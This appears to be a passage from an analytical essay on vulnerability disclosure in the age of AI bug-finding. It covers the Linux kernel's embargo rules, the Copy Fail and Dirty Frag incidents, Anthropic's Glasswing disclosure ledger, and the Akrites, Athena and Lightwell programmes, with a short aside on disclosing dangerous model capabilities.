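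Distributors have their own private list, linux-distros, which the security project Openwall runs. Members agree to keep a report secret until a set date, at most 14 days after the first message. That period starts even if no one has written a fix, whereas the kernel team counts its own from when a fix is ready. Telling the distributors too early could therefore force a flaw to be disclosed before there is a fix to install, so the kernel team "strongly recommends" that finders wait until the maintainers have accepted one. The team leaves it to the finder to notify the distributors, and if the finder doesn't, they learn of the flaw when everyone else does.

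### The encrypted process for hardware flaws

Flaws in processors, such as Meltdown and Spectre, usually affect every operating system, so rival companies have to prepare their fixes together. Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* sets out a separate and much stricter process for them. In October 2025 its three security officers were Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases and signs messages as Greg KH, and Thomas Gleixner. The process works roughly like this:

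1. The finder sends an encrypted report, and the officers set up an encrypted mailing list for that one incident.
2. The officers pick the developers they need, who agree to a memorandum of understanding before they see the details. If they later want an expert from outside the companies already informed, the company that reported the flaw has five working days to object.
3. The developers write and review patches on the list and store them in a private repository. They may not discuss the flaw anywhere else, or test patches on shared machines such as an employer's build farm.
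4. Everyone involved negotiates a release date, and the fixes become public for everybody at the same moment.

The memorandum takes the place of a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who breaks it loses access to the current incident and all future ones, a penalty the developers call "a highly effective deterrent in our community". They give no figures, but the threat is believable for someone whose career depends on kernel work. It would be a weaker deterrent for a company that expected to need the list only once.

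The Linux Foundation runs the servers for these lists. Its technical staff could read the messages, but their employment contracts require confidentiality. So an open-source foundation can support confidential technical work, and this one has done so without changing how the rest of the kernel is developed. OASIS forbids its Open Projects from doing such work confidentially, except on flaws in their own output. But the kernel's hardware lists also deal only with flaws, and each incident is supposed to end with published code.

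### Repairing in public without explaining why

Ordinary software flaws get less protection. Developers, especially those working on the kernel's networking code, usually explain the danger privately and post the fix to a public list, where it looks like a routine change. If few people notice, distributors have time to prepare before attackers understand what the change was for.

*Dirty Frag*, by Laovakul and Pawanawiwat of Reconix, a company that sells security testing, explains the weakness in this. Reviewers can't approve a patch unless its description tells them what was wrong, and everyone else on the list reads the same description. The paper also claims that no fix can enter the kernel without public review. That may be true of the usual route, but the hardware process shows that developers can review patches privately when they think it is worth the considerable effort. They lose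 most of their reviewers and test machines, and they have to keep updating the hidden patches to match public code that changes every day.

An easier precaution is to write less about each fix. Willy Tarreau (2026), a longtime kernel developer who handles reports on the security list, describes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* removing unneeded details from the messages that accompany fixes and then releasing the fixes promptly. Yves-Alexis Perez objected, in a message that Greg KH (2026) quotes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that this also hides important fixes from the people who package the code for users. Perez wrote that they have no time to study every change to every project and "definitely miss things" without a warning. Their task is harder than that of attackers, who need to recognise only one useful fix rather than all of them.

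Quiet fixes worked best when few people had time to read routine changes. Language models have made that reading quick. Torvalds recalled in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that a blog post had explained the implications of one fix within three hours.

### Copy Fail

The security firm Theori found the Copy Fail flaw with the help of its own AI tools. The flaw let anyone with a basic account take full control of a machine. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that it also let a compromised program escape from a container, the isolated environment in which cloud companies run software.

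A working exploit for Copy Fail became public on 29 April 2026. Distributors had received no warning, so they had to prepare updates while the exploit was circulating. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

There was no distributors' embargo to break in this case. The kernel's security team doesn't notify distributors, and distributors can't ask about a flaw they haven't heard of, so no step in the kernel's procedure would have caught the omission.

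### Dirty Frag

Copy Fail led other researchers to look at the same part of the kernel. One of them, Hyunwoo Kim, found two related flaws that together gave an attacker full control of most Linux systems. One was in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other was in code that supports AFS, a file system shared over a network. The IPsec flaw had been there since January 2017. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat reconstruct most of the dates from Kim's account and the public mailing lists:

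- On 29 April Kim reported the AFS flaw to the kernel's private list and posted a patch for it on the public networking list.
- On 30 April Kim did the same for the IPsec flaw. Nine hours later another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported the IPsec flaw privately, having found it independently.
- On 4 May Chen publicly posted a different patch for the IPsec flaw, using the approach that the kernel eventually adopted.
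- By 7 May the networking maintainers had accepted that patch into their public code. Kim then told the distributors' list about both flaws, under an embargo that would end on 12 May. They agreed that Kim would publish everything at once if a third party published first.
- Later on 7 May a third party published an exploit for the IPsec flaw. The distributors' maintainers agreed that the embargo was over, and Kim released the full account with a working exploit for the pair.
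- On 8 May a fix for the IPsec flaw was available in the stable kernels, but no released version fixed the AFS flaw, as Greg KH (2026) confirmed in *Dirty Frag*.

The distributors therefore had less than a day's warning of flaws whose patches had been public for a week. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches or workarounds by 8 May, while several other distributors were still working on theirs. Administrators who couldn't wait could disable the affected code, but they would lose IPsec or AFS. By 11 May Microsoft had seen a small number of attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

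### A reader of the public fix

Early reports did not establish whether someone on the distributors' list had leaked the flaw or an outsider had found it independently. The same day, SiCk (2026), the developer who published the exploit, described in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* reading the public fix for the IPsec flaw, recognising what it repaired and building an exploit from it. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo, had not seen Kim's work and did not know about the 12 May date.

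The account is plausible, although SiCk had an obvious reason to deny breaking an embargo. The fix was public, as SiCk says, and the exploit covered only the IPsec flaw, whereas a leak from the distributors' list could have revealed both flaws. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, accepted the explanation in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (James 2026) and thanked SiCk for correcting the record. SiCk's account applies to "at least one" of the exploits then in circulation, so another could have come from a different source, but no one seems to have shown that one did.

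So the third party inferred the flaw from the fix. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* supports this despite its headline. It quotes the same developer, under the first name Trevor, as saying "Anyone can read code commits" and that no AI was involved. The parallel discovery was Chen's, and Chen reported it privately.

SiCk also had a hint, because Brad Spengler, a well-known kernel security specialist, had publicly described the fix as belonging to the same class as Copy Fail. His remark is a good example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since readers could learn from it which of many routine changes deserved their attention, even though it contained no secret.

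A longer or better-policed embargo on the distributors' list would not have helped, because the information escaped through the public patch. Kim could have kept the information private by asking for private review, or shortened the exposure by warning the distributors on 30 April. But the kernel team advises against an early warning, and the distributors' 14-day limit would have started while Kim and Chen were still working out the right fix. Private review would probably have protected these flaws better, though it's less clear for how long, since Chen arrived nine hours after Kim.

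### Treating AI-found flaws as public

The kernel's developers were already rewriting their rules when Dirty Frag came out. On 3 May Tarreau had proposed new documentation to explain which bugs belong on the private list. Three days later Torvalds suggested a simpler rule, under which any security bug found with ordinary AI tools is public, because others can find it the same way.

The two of them were reacting to a change in the reports they received. In an account that Willison (2026) republished on 3 April, Tarreau said the private list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week over the following year, with AI-written rubbish accounting for the increase. Since January 2026 it had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. He said different people were also now reporting the same bug "on a daily basis", which had never happened before.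 Greg KH (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicates arrived within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the exchange with Torvalds, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) mentions up to three reports of one issue in two days.

These are busy people's impressions rather than a count, but they allow a rough estimate. If "daily" meant one duplicate a day among five to ten reports, 10 to 20 per cent of reports would repeat a flaw someone else had already reported. Most flaws would then still have only one finder known to the list when they were fixed. The actual number of finders must be higher, since criminals and spies who find flaws don't report them.

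Tarreau agreed with most of Torvalds's proposal but called its premise "only 99.9% true", because someone who knows how to steer an AI tool can find a flaw that others miss, and luck matters even more. He wanted an exception for such cases but couldn't think how to write one, since most people who report AI-found bugs believe they have done something exceptional. Torvalds (2026), in *Documentation*, made a similar joke about wording that asks people to judge their own importance. He preferred a rule suggested by Peter Zijlstra, which would let people post a program that merely crashes the kernel, but not a full exploit.

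The final wording is stricter about reproducers and leaves out Tarreau's exception. Anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think that nobody else knows about it. They should not post a reproducer, only say that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Greg KH (2026) approved the text on 8 May, the day after the Dirty Frag embargo collapsed. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reported that the text became part of the documentation for Linux 7.1. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reported that Torvalds called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable" on 17 May.

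The rule separates knowledge of a flaw from the means of exploiting it. This makes sense if writing the exploit is the hard part, but according to the kernel's own documentation, AI tools can often write reproducers too. The protection may therefore last only as long as attackers find it harder to exploit a flaw than to discover one.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three widely used programs that look up internet addresses, among those who agree that embargoes on AI-found flaws achieve little.

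ROI AI (2026) dissents in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, arguing that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. ROI AI submits such reports itself and has an interest in how projects receive them. It also doubts that duplicates are common, because none of the dozen or so flaws it reported to one major project had been identified as a duplicate. This is weak evidence, since a batch of 12 reports would contain no duplicates about 28 per cent of the time even if 10 per cent of all reports were duplicates.

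Greg Dahlman, quoted by iTnews, makes a better point: shorter embargoes do nothing to close the gap between the effort of finding flaws and the effort of repairing them. He is right, but it doesn't follow that longer embargoes would help.

### Whether secrecy makes fixes worse

Torvalds's second reason for publicity doesn't depend on AI. He thinks that keeping a bug private only makes it harder to deal with. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely. People who report to a private list also can't see one another's reports, so they duplicate work they would have seen in a public thread.

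Dirty Frag gives this some support. The fix for the IPsec flaw followed Chen's public patch rather than Kim's first attempt. But Chen had already reported the same flaw to the private list, and the security officers could have introduced the two researchers there. A second expert helped, but it is unclear whether public involvement did.

The argument is also weaker for flaws that are hard to find. Publishing a flaw brings in more reviewers, and publishing an easy one gives attackers little they couldn't get from a few hours with an AI tool. But if a specialist found the flaw by guiding a model through weeks of false starts, publication saves attackers those weeks. Tarreau's missing exception was meant for this sort of work. Tarreau estimated that such work is rare in the kernel, where thousands of people can run the same tools on the same code. A week earlier, Tarreau had pointed out that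 a determined researcher can succeed with a small model by running it repeatedly.

### A model of rediscovery

A few days can make a large difference to the chance that a flaw stays secret. Suppose that other finders appear at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of one every *m* days. The probability that nobody else has found the flaw after *t* days is then e^(−*t*/*m*). With one finder every 10 days, that probability is e^(−0.7), or 0.50, after 7 days and e^(−1.4), or 0.25, after 14 days.

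| Average time between finders | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.03 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| 10 days | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Under 0.01 |
| 100 days | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Embargoes of 90 days made sense when finders were as rare as in the bottom row. At a rate of one finder every 10 days, someone else will almost certainly find the flaw before a 90-day embargo ends, and will usually find it even within the 30-day limits that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced.

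Nobody has measured the 10-day figure, and the true figure varies. If it had applied to the IPsec flaw, the chance of a second finder within nine hours would have been less than 4 per cent. Copy Fail had probably sent many people to the same code at once, though Chen's discovery may have been a coincidence. Theori had already said that its scans had found further flaws in that area, which it was keeping private. People who read the same news and start using the same new model in the same week are not searching independently.

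Flaws also differ in how quickly people find them. If half of them attract a finder every 2 days on average and half every 100 days, about 43 per cent would still be secret after 14 days, and nearly all of those would be the ones that are hard to find. A flaw that has stayed secret for two weeks is therefore probably less likely to be found in the next two than the average flaw was at the start. A single deadline does not account for this, though it is difficult to see how a maintainer could sort the flaws in advance.

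More important, the model counts every finder as a loss of secrecy, but many finders are harmless. Chen knew about the IPsec flaw for a week without putting anyone at risk. If finders appear every 10 days on average, but only one in ten would attack someone or publish an exploit, a dangerous one appears every 100 days on average. The chance of a week passing without a dangerous finder is then 93 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if every finder is dangerous. The duplicates on the kernel's private list come entirely from people who chose to report privately, so they are little evidence of how many finders are dangerous. This is a gap in the maintainers' case, but it doesn't justify long embargoes, because nobody knows the proportion of dangerous finders, and a single capable attacker can do a great deal of damage in 90 days.

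A public patch can also reveal the flaw. If someone works out the flaw from the patch after 10 days on average, and independent finders also appear every 10 days on average, the secret lasts 5 days on average and has a 25 per cent chance of surviving a week. Keeping the patch private removes only the first risk. The calculation also omits the benefit of the delay. A week of secrecy may justify a 50 per cent risk if every distributor uses it to prepare an update, but it has no benefit if the report sits unread in a crowded inbox.

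### Why dangerous capabilities may differ

The engineer's use of AI is not enough reason to apply the kernel's rule to the pathogen finding. Anyone can download and search the kernel's source code, but only the developer can query a model before its release. Outsiders therefore can't rediscover what that model can do, although they may find the same ability in a rival's model.

After a model's release, anyone with an account can ask it the same questions and possibly rediscover a dangerous answer, but recognising one is harder than recognising a kernel flaw. A researcher who suspects a kernel flaw can run a reproducer to check within seconds, and the kernel team doesn't count a problem as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it. Someone who gets a chatbot to describe how to enhance a pathogen needs expert knowledge, and perhaps a laboratory, to tell a real method from a confidently stated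 mistake. Many people might therefore receive the dangerous answer without knowing it was real. They could learn that from an expert's public report, and a count of duplicate reports wouldn't measure this harm.

Publishing a capability also does less good than publishing a kernel flaw, because defenders have no update to install. A public report might, however, prompt the model's developer to repair a safeguard sooner. Even if a second person were certain to find the same capability within a month, publication would reveal it to everyone rather than to just one more person.

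Kernel developers discuss a bug in public but hold back the reproducer, and a similar division might still be useful for AI. An AI developer could announce that a named model gives serious help with a pathogen but keep the questions and answers private. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could block the questions before making the announcement. Announcing the problem would be riskier for an open-weight model, because attackers would learn which model to keep a copy of.

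## Akrites and Project Glasswing

Kernel developers decided in 2026 to treat AI-found flaws as public, but much of the software industry set up confidential programmes to handle them. The Linux Foundation joined one of these, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in April and announced its own, Akrites, in June. Akrites grew partly out of the surge in flaw reports that began with Glasswing. It is the best test so far of whether an open-source foundation can run a confidential body.

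### The Linux Foundation's part in Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had kept off general release because of its hacking ability, so that they could look for flaws in important software. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, lists the Foundation as a partner alongside Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several other large companies. (Zemlin is the Foundation's chief executive.)

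The Foundation mainly contributes its connection to maintainers, who could rarely afford such a model. Zemlin says they will get access for free. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the programme and donated $2.5 million through the Foundation to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security.

The Foundation does not host Glasswing, so Anthropic decides who gets access and what becomes public. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged the programme with its scheme for verifying security professionals and divided access into three tiers.

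Some of Glasswing's results never reach the public. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco search their own software and can patch the flaws they find without announcing them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's figures leave out these findings. Outsiders can measure only the other part of the work, in which Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports flaws to their maintainers.

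### A public ledger of secret findings

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a web page, along with a ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report. An entry begins as a hash, a string of characters that a fixed formula computes from the full text of the finding. Nobody can feasibly recover a long text from its hash, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash.

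After the private repair period ends, Anthropic publishes the details. Anyone can then run the same formula on them (SHA-3-512, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*) and check the result against the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding in exactly that form when it posted the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

This is a clever way to hold Anthropic accountable for what it keeps secret. Attackers learn roughly how many unfixed flaws Anthropic knows about, and almost nothing else. The Frontier Model Forum could keep a similar ledger of its members' exchanges, which would at least let outsiders see how much members use the channel.

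### Reported flaws and fixed flaws

By 2 November Anthropic's scans had produced these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from AI scans | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by the project after the report | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

The last figure attracted the most attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed (about 4 per cent of the total), 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had yet to report.

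It isn't fair to compare the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a much worse rate of 0.6 per cent. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, and many of the candidates may not be flaws at all.

Even the 4 per cent is probably too low, because the ledger lags behind events. Anthropic counts 629 reported flaws that have since been patched, whether or not the maintainer replied, which is 12 per cent of reports. In May the figure was 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596, according to the page's totals as copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). So the proportion of reports that led to a patch doubled while the number of reports tripled. Many reports were also recent. Anthropic added well over half of the ledger's entries after 8 September, according to figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers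 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of these flaws, a little over three a day. At that rate, clearing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. Some of those will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, but Anthropic is still sending new reports.

Anthropic says some candidates remain unreported because it has too few people to validate them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it said that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It attributes the slow progress after a report to the rising number of reports that maintainers receive from all sources.

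Its remedy for the first problem may well make the second one worse. Since 8 October, projects have been able to enrol in OSS Scanner, a free service that sends them the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. By November, nearly two thirds of the reports that maintainers had received from Anthropic had been sent without human review.

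Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, published the results for 34 of the reports that Anthropic sent. Of these, 19 described no vulnerability, six described one of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. That is far from Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 94.2 per cent, but the claim covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and it counts duplicates as correct. curl is also an unusually well-examined project, so other maintainers may get more useful reports. (VulnCheck, which publicised the curl figures, sells data on vulnerabilities and has some interest in deflating a rival source.)

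### Members, fees and donated engineers

Akrites' founders want to supply the missing labour. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the initiative on 25 June with nineteen founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone, and security firms such as Chainguard and Zscaler. Meta is the only one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members that is not a founding member.

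According to Poireault (2026), *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, members pay a fee at one of three levels (Associate, General and Premier) and donate between one and ten engineers each. On those terms, the founders would provide between 19 and 190 engineers. Akrites' *Open Letter* also lets companies fund engineers instead of sending their own. Public accounts don't give the fee amounts. Alpha-Omega is providing start-up funding.

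In the letter, the founders argue that dozens of companies scanning the same library separately will overwhelm its maintainers with reports, and that each additional party holding an unpatched vulnerability "raises the odds" of a leak. They want one shared security incident response team to handle the reports and deal with maintainers. They call confidentiality "non-negotiable" and describe an undisclosed flaw in a popular package as effectively a weapon.

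Pooling reports through Akrites can raise or lower the risk of leaks. If five companies find the same flaw and send it to Akrites, the shared team then knows about it as well as the five companies. Pooling helps if it gets the flaw fixed sooner or stops a sixth company from looking for it. But it also puts thousands of unfixed flaws on one platform, which any intelligence service would want to access. Before launch, Akrites asked security experts from its member companies to test the platform by attacking it.

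### One report from intake to publication

Suppose engineers at a member bank use a restricted AI model to scan a popular image library and find that a malformed picture lets an attacker run commands on the bank's servers.

The bank has to send Akrites a patch along with its report of the flaw. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that anyone who wants the team's help "must submit a patch". The team then decides how urgent the report is, partly from priority lists that members supply, so paying members have some say over which flaws it looks at first.

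Next the team checks whether the flaw is real by running the bank's proof of concept, the code that demonstrates the attack, and tests the proposed fix. It also uses language models to compare the report with others, because reporters can describe the same bug very differently. One might send a crash log and another a paragraph about memory handling. By August, Robinson had received thousands of reports and estimated that 30 per cent were duplicates.

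By default, maintainers hear about the flaw only after all this. Perron (2026), who directs the response team, says in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that the team will validate each finding and "get a patch ready before any disclosure", though it will try to involve maintainers early in writing the fix. A busy maintainer will probably welcome a tested patch. But the maintainer knows the code best, and might have written a better fix in an hour if told about the flaw on the first day.

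Akrites follows each project's own embargo policy, so maintainers who dislike secrecy don't have to accept it. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October, curl has taken low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues. The kernel's rule goes further and makes any bug found with AI public. If Akrites follows these policies literally, many flaws in two of the most widely used open-source programs will have no embargo.

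The Foundation already has a detailed procedure for projects that want an embargo. The procedure is in the *Security Policy* of OSS-SIRT, a response team that OpenSSF set up before Akrites existed. Akrites probably works in much the same way, since Perron uses that team's name in his job title. Reports are marked "TLP:RED", the strictest level of a common labelling system, which limits information to the individuals who receive it. The team commits to replying within two business days and making a first assessment within ten, and plans for publication within 90 days.

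The maintainers then review the patch and can change or refuse it. Once they have accepted it and the embargo is over, Akrites publishes the details. Perron says the team will use existing disclosure processes for this stage and is looking into how to work with the Linux distributors.

If the image library has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself. This worried some developers, who had heard that Akrites would take over any project that fixed its bugs too slowly. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in the same discussion as Perron that the promise applies only to packages that nobody maintains. Someone will still have to decide when a package with an unresponsive maintainer counts as unmaintained.

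### Why the Linux Foundation can host this and OASIS can't

According to its website, Akrites is a Linux Foundation project. It does not appear to have published a charter, so its exact legal form is uncertain, but the Foundation has a standard arrangement for groups with paying members. The companies sign a participation agreement and pay into a "directed fund", money that the Foundation holds for one purpose. A governing board oversees the fund, and any associated software project has separate technical rules. Linux Foundation's *ELISA Participation Agreement* (2020), for a group that works on Linux in safety-critical systems, follows this arrangement. Akrites' fees and membership levels suggest that it does too.

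The arrangement leaves plenty of room for secrecy. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Participation Agreement* (2022), written for its financial-sector body, has each technical project's own charter govern its technical oversight, so one project can work entirely in public while another keeps its reports private. OASIS, by contrast, applies the same rules to every Open Project, and they require publicly visible tools. An OASIS project that adopted Akrites' procedures would break section 9.1 the first time it handled a report about somebody else's software.

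The Foundation also had experience with confidential handling, since it already ran the kernel's encrypted lists for hardware flaws. Its cloud-software body, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), offers projects a ready-made embargo policy. CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy* requires that information about a flaw "not be hinted at" before the agreed date, and that any recipient who leaks it report exactly what leaked and to whom.

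Akrites is in some tension with the Foundation's advice on reporting flaws. The Foundation's *Strengthening Security* tells people who find a flaw to report it directly to the project concerned, because the Foundation doesn't want "any impediment" between the finder and whoever can fix it. Akrites puts a team of engineers from other companies between the two. Perron has promised to use the reporting procedures that bigger projects already have, which partly resolves the tension.

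The Foundation has kept as much of Akrites open as it can. Fixes go back to the original projects, and Robinson says anyone will be able to use the finished platform's code. The public cannot see the reports stored on the platform. It builds on VINCE, which CERT/CC developed in 2020 for coordinating disclosures.

The missing charter matters more than the source code because, without it, outsiders can't tell whether Akrites keeps donated engineers away from reports about flaws in software their employers run, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. A donated engineer still works for a company that probably runs the affected software. If an engineer from JPMorganChase reads a report about a flaw in the bank's own payment system, the "TLP:RED" label forbids warning colleagues, but the temptation to do so would be considerable.

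### Whether Akrites is working

In August, Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. The reports that Robinson mentioned had arrived before the platform was ready, and the team was still testing its tools with a mix of real and invented data. There appears to be no public confirmation that automated reporting began in September, and Akrites has not published a count of fixes.

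Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that the system could handle tens of thousands of reports and produce between a few dozen and several hundred patches a day. Maintainers have been landing about three patches a day for Anthropic's findings. If Akrites received 10,000 reports and 30 per cent were duplicates, 7,000 flaws would remain. The team would need 140 days to patch them at 50 a day, or just over three weeks at 300 a day.

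The patches that the Akrites team writes make nobody safer until a maintainer accepts them. If a volunteer can review only two patches a week, having a machine write them overnight will not clear a year's backlog any faster. Akrites could help by sending fewer, better patches. Requiring a working fix should also discourage people from forwarding whatever their AI tool produced.

Akrites shows that an open host can set up a confidential body and recruit direct competitors to it. It is not yet known whether the body keeps its secrets and fixes flaws faster than the projects would have done alone. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that starting and promoting a community project is much easier than coordinating disclosure on a large scale.

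### Athena, Lightwell and Gold Eagle

Two commercial programmes have reported more results so far. Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, launched Athena on 15 June. Members submit undisclosed flaws through an encrypted portal and choose who may see them and for how long. Chainguard patches the software privately and gives members the repaired versions before public disclosure, while security companies in the group add ways to block attacks. The group then reports the flaws to the original projects. At launch, Chainguard had processed about 20,000 vulnerabilities and shipped just over 2,000 patches. It said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July.

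Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, serves companies that can't easily upgrade. A bank may have run the same version of a library for ten years and tested everything else against it. Red Hat adapts a security fix to that old version and delivers a signed copy. *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (Hall, 2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat opened the service to customers outside finance in October. The draft announcement Hall received on a Friday put the number of repaired Java flaws at 300, and the final version on Monday put it at 400.

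Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat also belong to Akrites, which expects to receive findings from both Athena and Lightwell. Those two programmes are meant to protect their own members and customers, while Akrites aims to get fixes into the public version that everyone uses.

The US government has its own plan, Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July and described as "a coordinated system to receive and patch cyber vulnerabilities". The White House intends to create a clearinghouse for open-source software and companies that run critical infrastructure, with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury and the Department of Defense among the participants. Akrites' founders say they will coordinate with governments. Some maintainers may be less willing to, because American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own intelligence work.

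### Corbet's objection to secrecy

When Akrites launched, Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, questioned its basis. He argued that if language models are finding the flaws, the flaws aren't secret, and treating them as secret could delay the fixes. One person who replied wanted to go further and publish every flaw as soon as someone finds it, with a draft patch that maintainers could adapt and users could apply to their own copies.

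Others disagreed. One pointed out that the easy flaws will run out, and then even the best model will need careful guidance from someone who knows the project. Another thought a short private period would let maintainers look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. That is a good reason to delay publication for a few days, because attackers can use a published bug to work out what else to search for.

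The kernel's experience supports Corbet on flaws that ordinary tools can find. Akrites' figures are less clear. If 30 of every 100 reports are duplicates, the 100 reports describe 70 flaws. If no flaw was reported more than twice, 30 of the 70, or 43 per cent, had a second finder. But duplicates may cluster, and Akrites' website describes popular libraries that get five reports of one flaw in a week. If every repeated flaw had five reports, the 30 duplicates would come from only seven or eight flaws, or about 11 per cent. In both cases, most flaws had only one known finder.

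Those finders are also an unrepresentative sample, because many of them have access to restricted models such as Mythos Preview, which criminals presumably lack. Two banks that run the same restricted model over the same library will often find the same bug, but that is little evidence that an attacker with a weaker model would find it. Corbet's argument will get stronger as comparable models become widely available. Akrites' founders seem to accept this, since they write that the window for getting ahead "will not stay open".

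I think Akrites should keep its embargoes very short. Robinson's requirement that each report include a patch ought to make this possible, since the slowest part of the work is supposed to be finished before the maintainer's deadline starts running. A 90-day target makes little sense for a flaw reported with a tested fix.

### Early protection for paying members

Saini raises a different problem in *Security and Vendor response*, written for the British open-technology group OpenUK. Under schemes such as Athena and Lightwell, companies repair software that belongs to everyone, but the organisations that can pay get the repairs first. A hospital that uses the free version of a library has to wait for repairs without knowing it.

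The vendors reply that attackers can turn a public patch into an exploit within hours, so publishing immediately would endanger everyone who hadn't yet updated. Saini concedes that this is "not obviously wrong". The practical case for charging is that somebody has to pay the engineers, and volunteers have not been able to keep up. A fix that a bank paid for also still helps a hospital once it reaches the public project. Red Hat says it submits every Lightwell fix to the original project for this reason.

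However, the vendors' argument about patches also applies to the copies they send their customers. Anyone with both the old and repaired versions of a library can compare them and work out the flaw. Chainguard's early versions go to more than two dozen coalition members and to its other customers, any of whom could have a dishonest employee or an intruder on the network. Such a person could attack everyone outside the scheme for as long as the public project lacks the fix.

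Saini therefore asks vendors to publish the time between a member receiving a repaired version and the fix reaching the public project, and the proportion of findings that ever lead to a fix there. According to Saini, no vendor publishes either figure. Anthropic's dashboard comes close to the second, with 629 patches from 5,087 reports, and shows that a company can release the number without helping attackers. Publishing a median delay would be equally harmless, and a vendor with a delay of two days would have good reason to publish it.

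Saini does not discuss Akrites, and the criticism applies to it less directly because Akrites sends its fixes to the public project. But it may still apply in part. The founders say they will measure success by how many systems have installed a patch rather than by its publication, and they promise to help operators of critical infrastructure deploy patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. Pat Opet of JPMorganChase supports "a mechanism that enables downstream operators of critical infrastructure" to get fixes into place in time. This could mean help with installing updates on the day of release, or it could mean early copies for these operators, who include several founding members.

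The Linux Foundation already has a precedent. In June, its financial-sector body set up OSERA, a group whose members include Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, to pay for repairs to old versions of shared software. In a trial, OSERA released some repaired versions of widely used Java frameworks through a members-only repository first.

Giving some users early access can be fair. Linux distributors get advance notice because they pass the fix on to millions of others, and a power company might have a good claim too, because of who depends on it. A membership fee is a poor test of that, and the Foundation's own antitrust policy cautions against benefits that put non-members at a serious disadvantage. Akrites could settle the question by publishing its criteria for early access along with Saini's two figures.

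### What Akrites leaves out

Akrites deals with flaws in open-source software. The earlier OpenSSF plan for a response team expressly excluded flaws in closed-source products, and Akrites' founders have not announced anything broader. Most frontier AI models are closed, so even an ordinary jailbreak of a closed model is outside Akrites' scope.

The engineer's pathogen finding would fail at the first step because the engineer couldn't submit a patch. If the model had open weights, Akrites might recognise it as something people download and depend on. But no patch would reach every existing copy, and publishing the details when the embargo ended would be the most dangerous part of the process.

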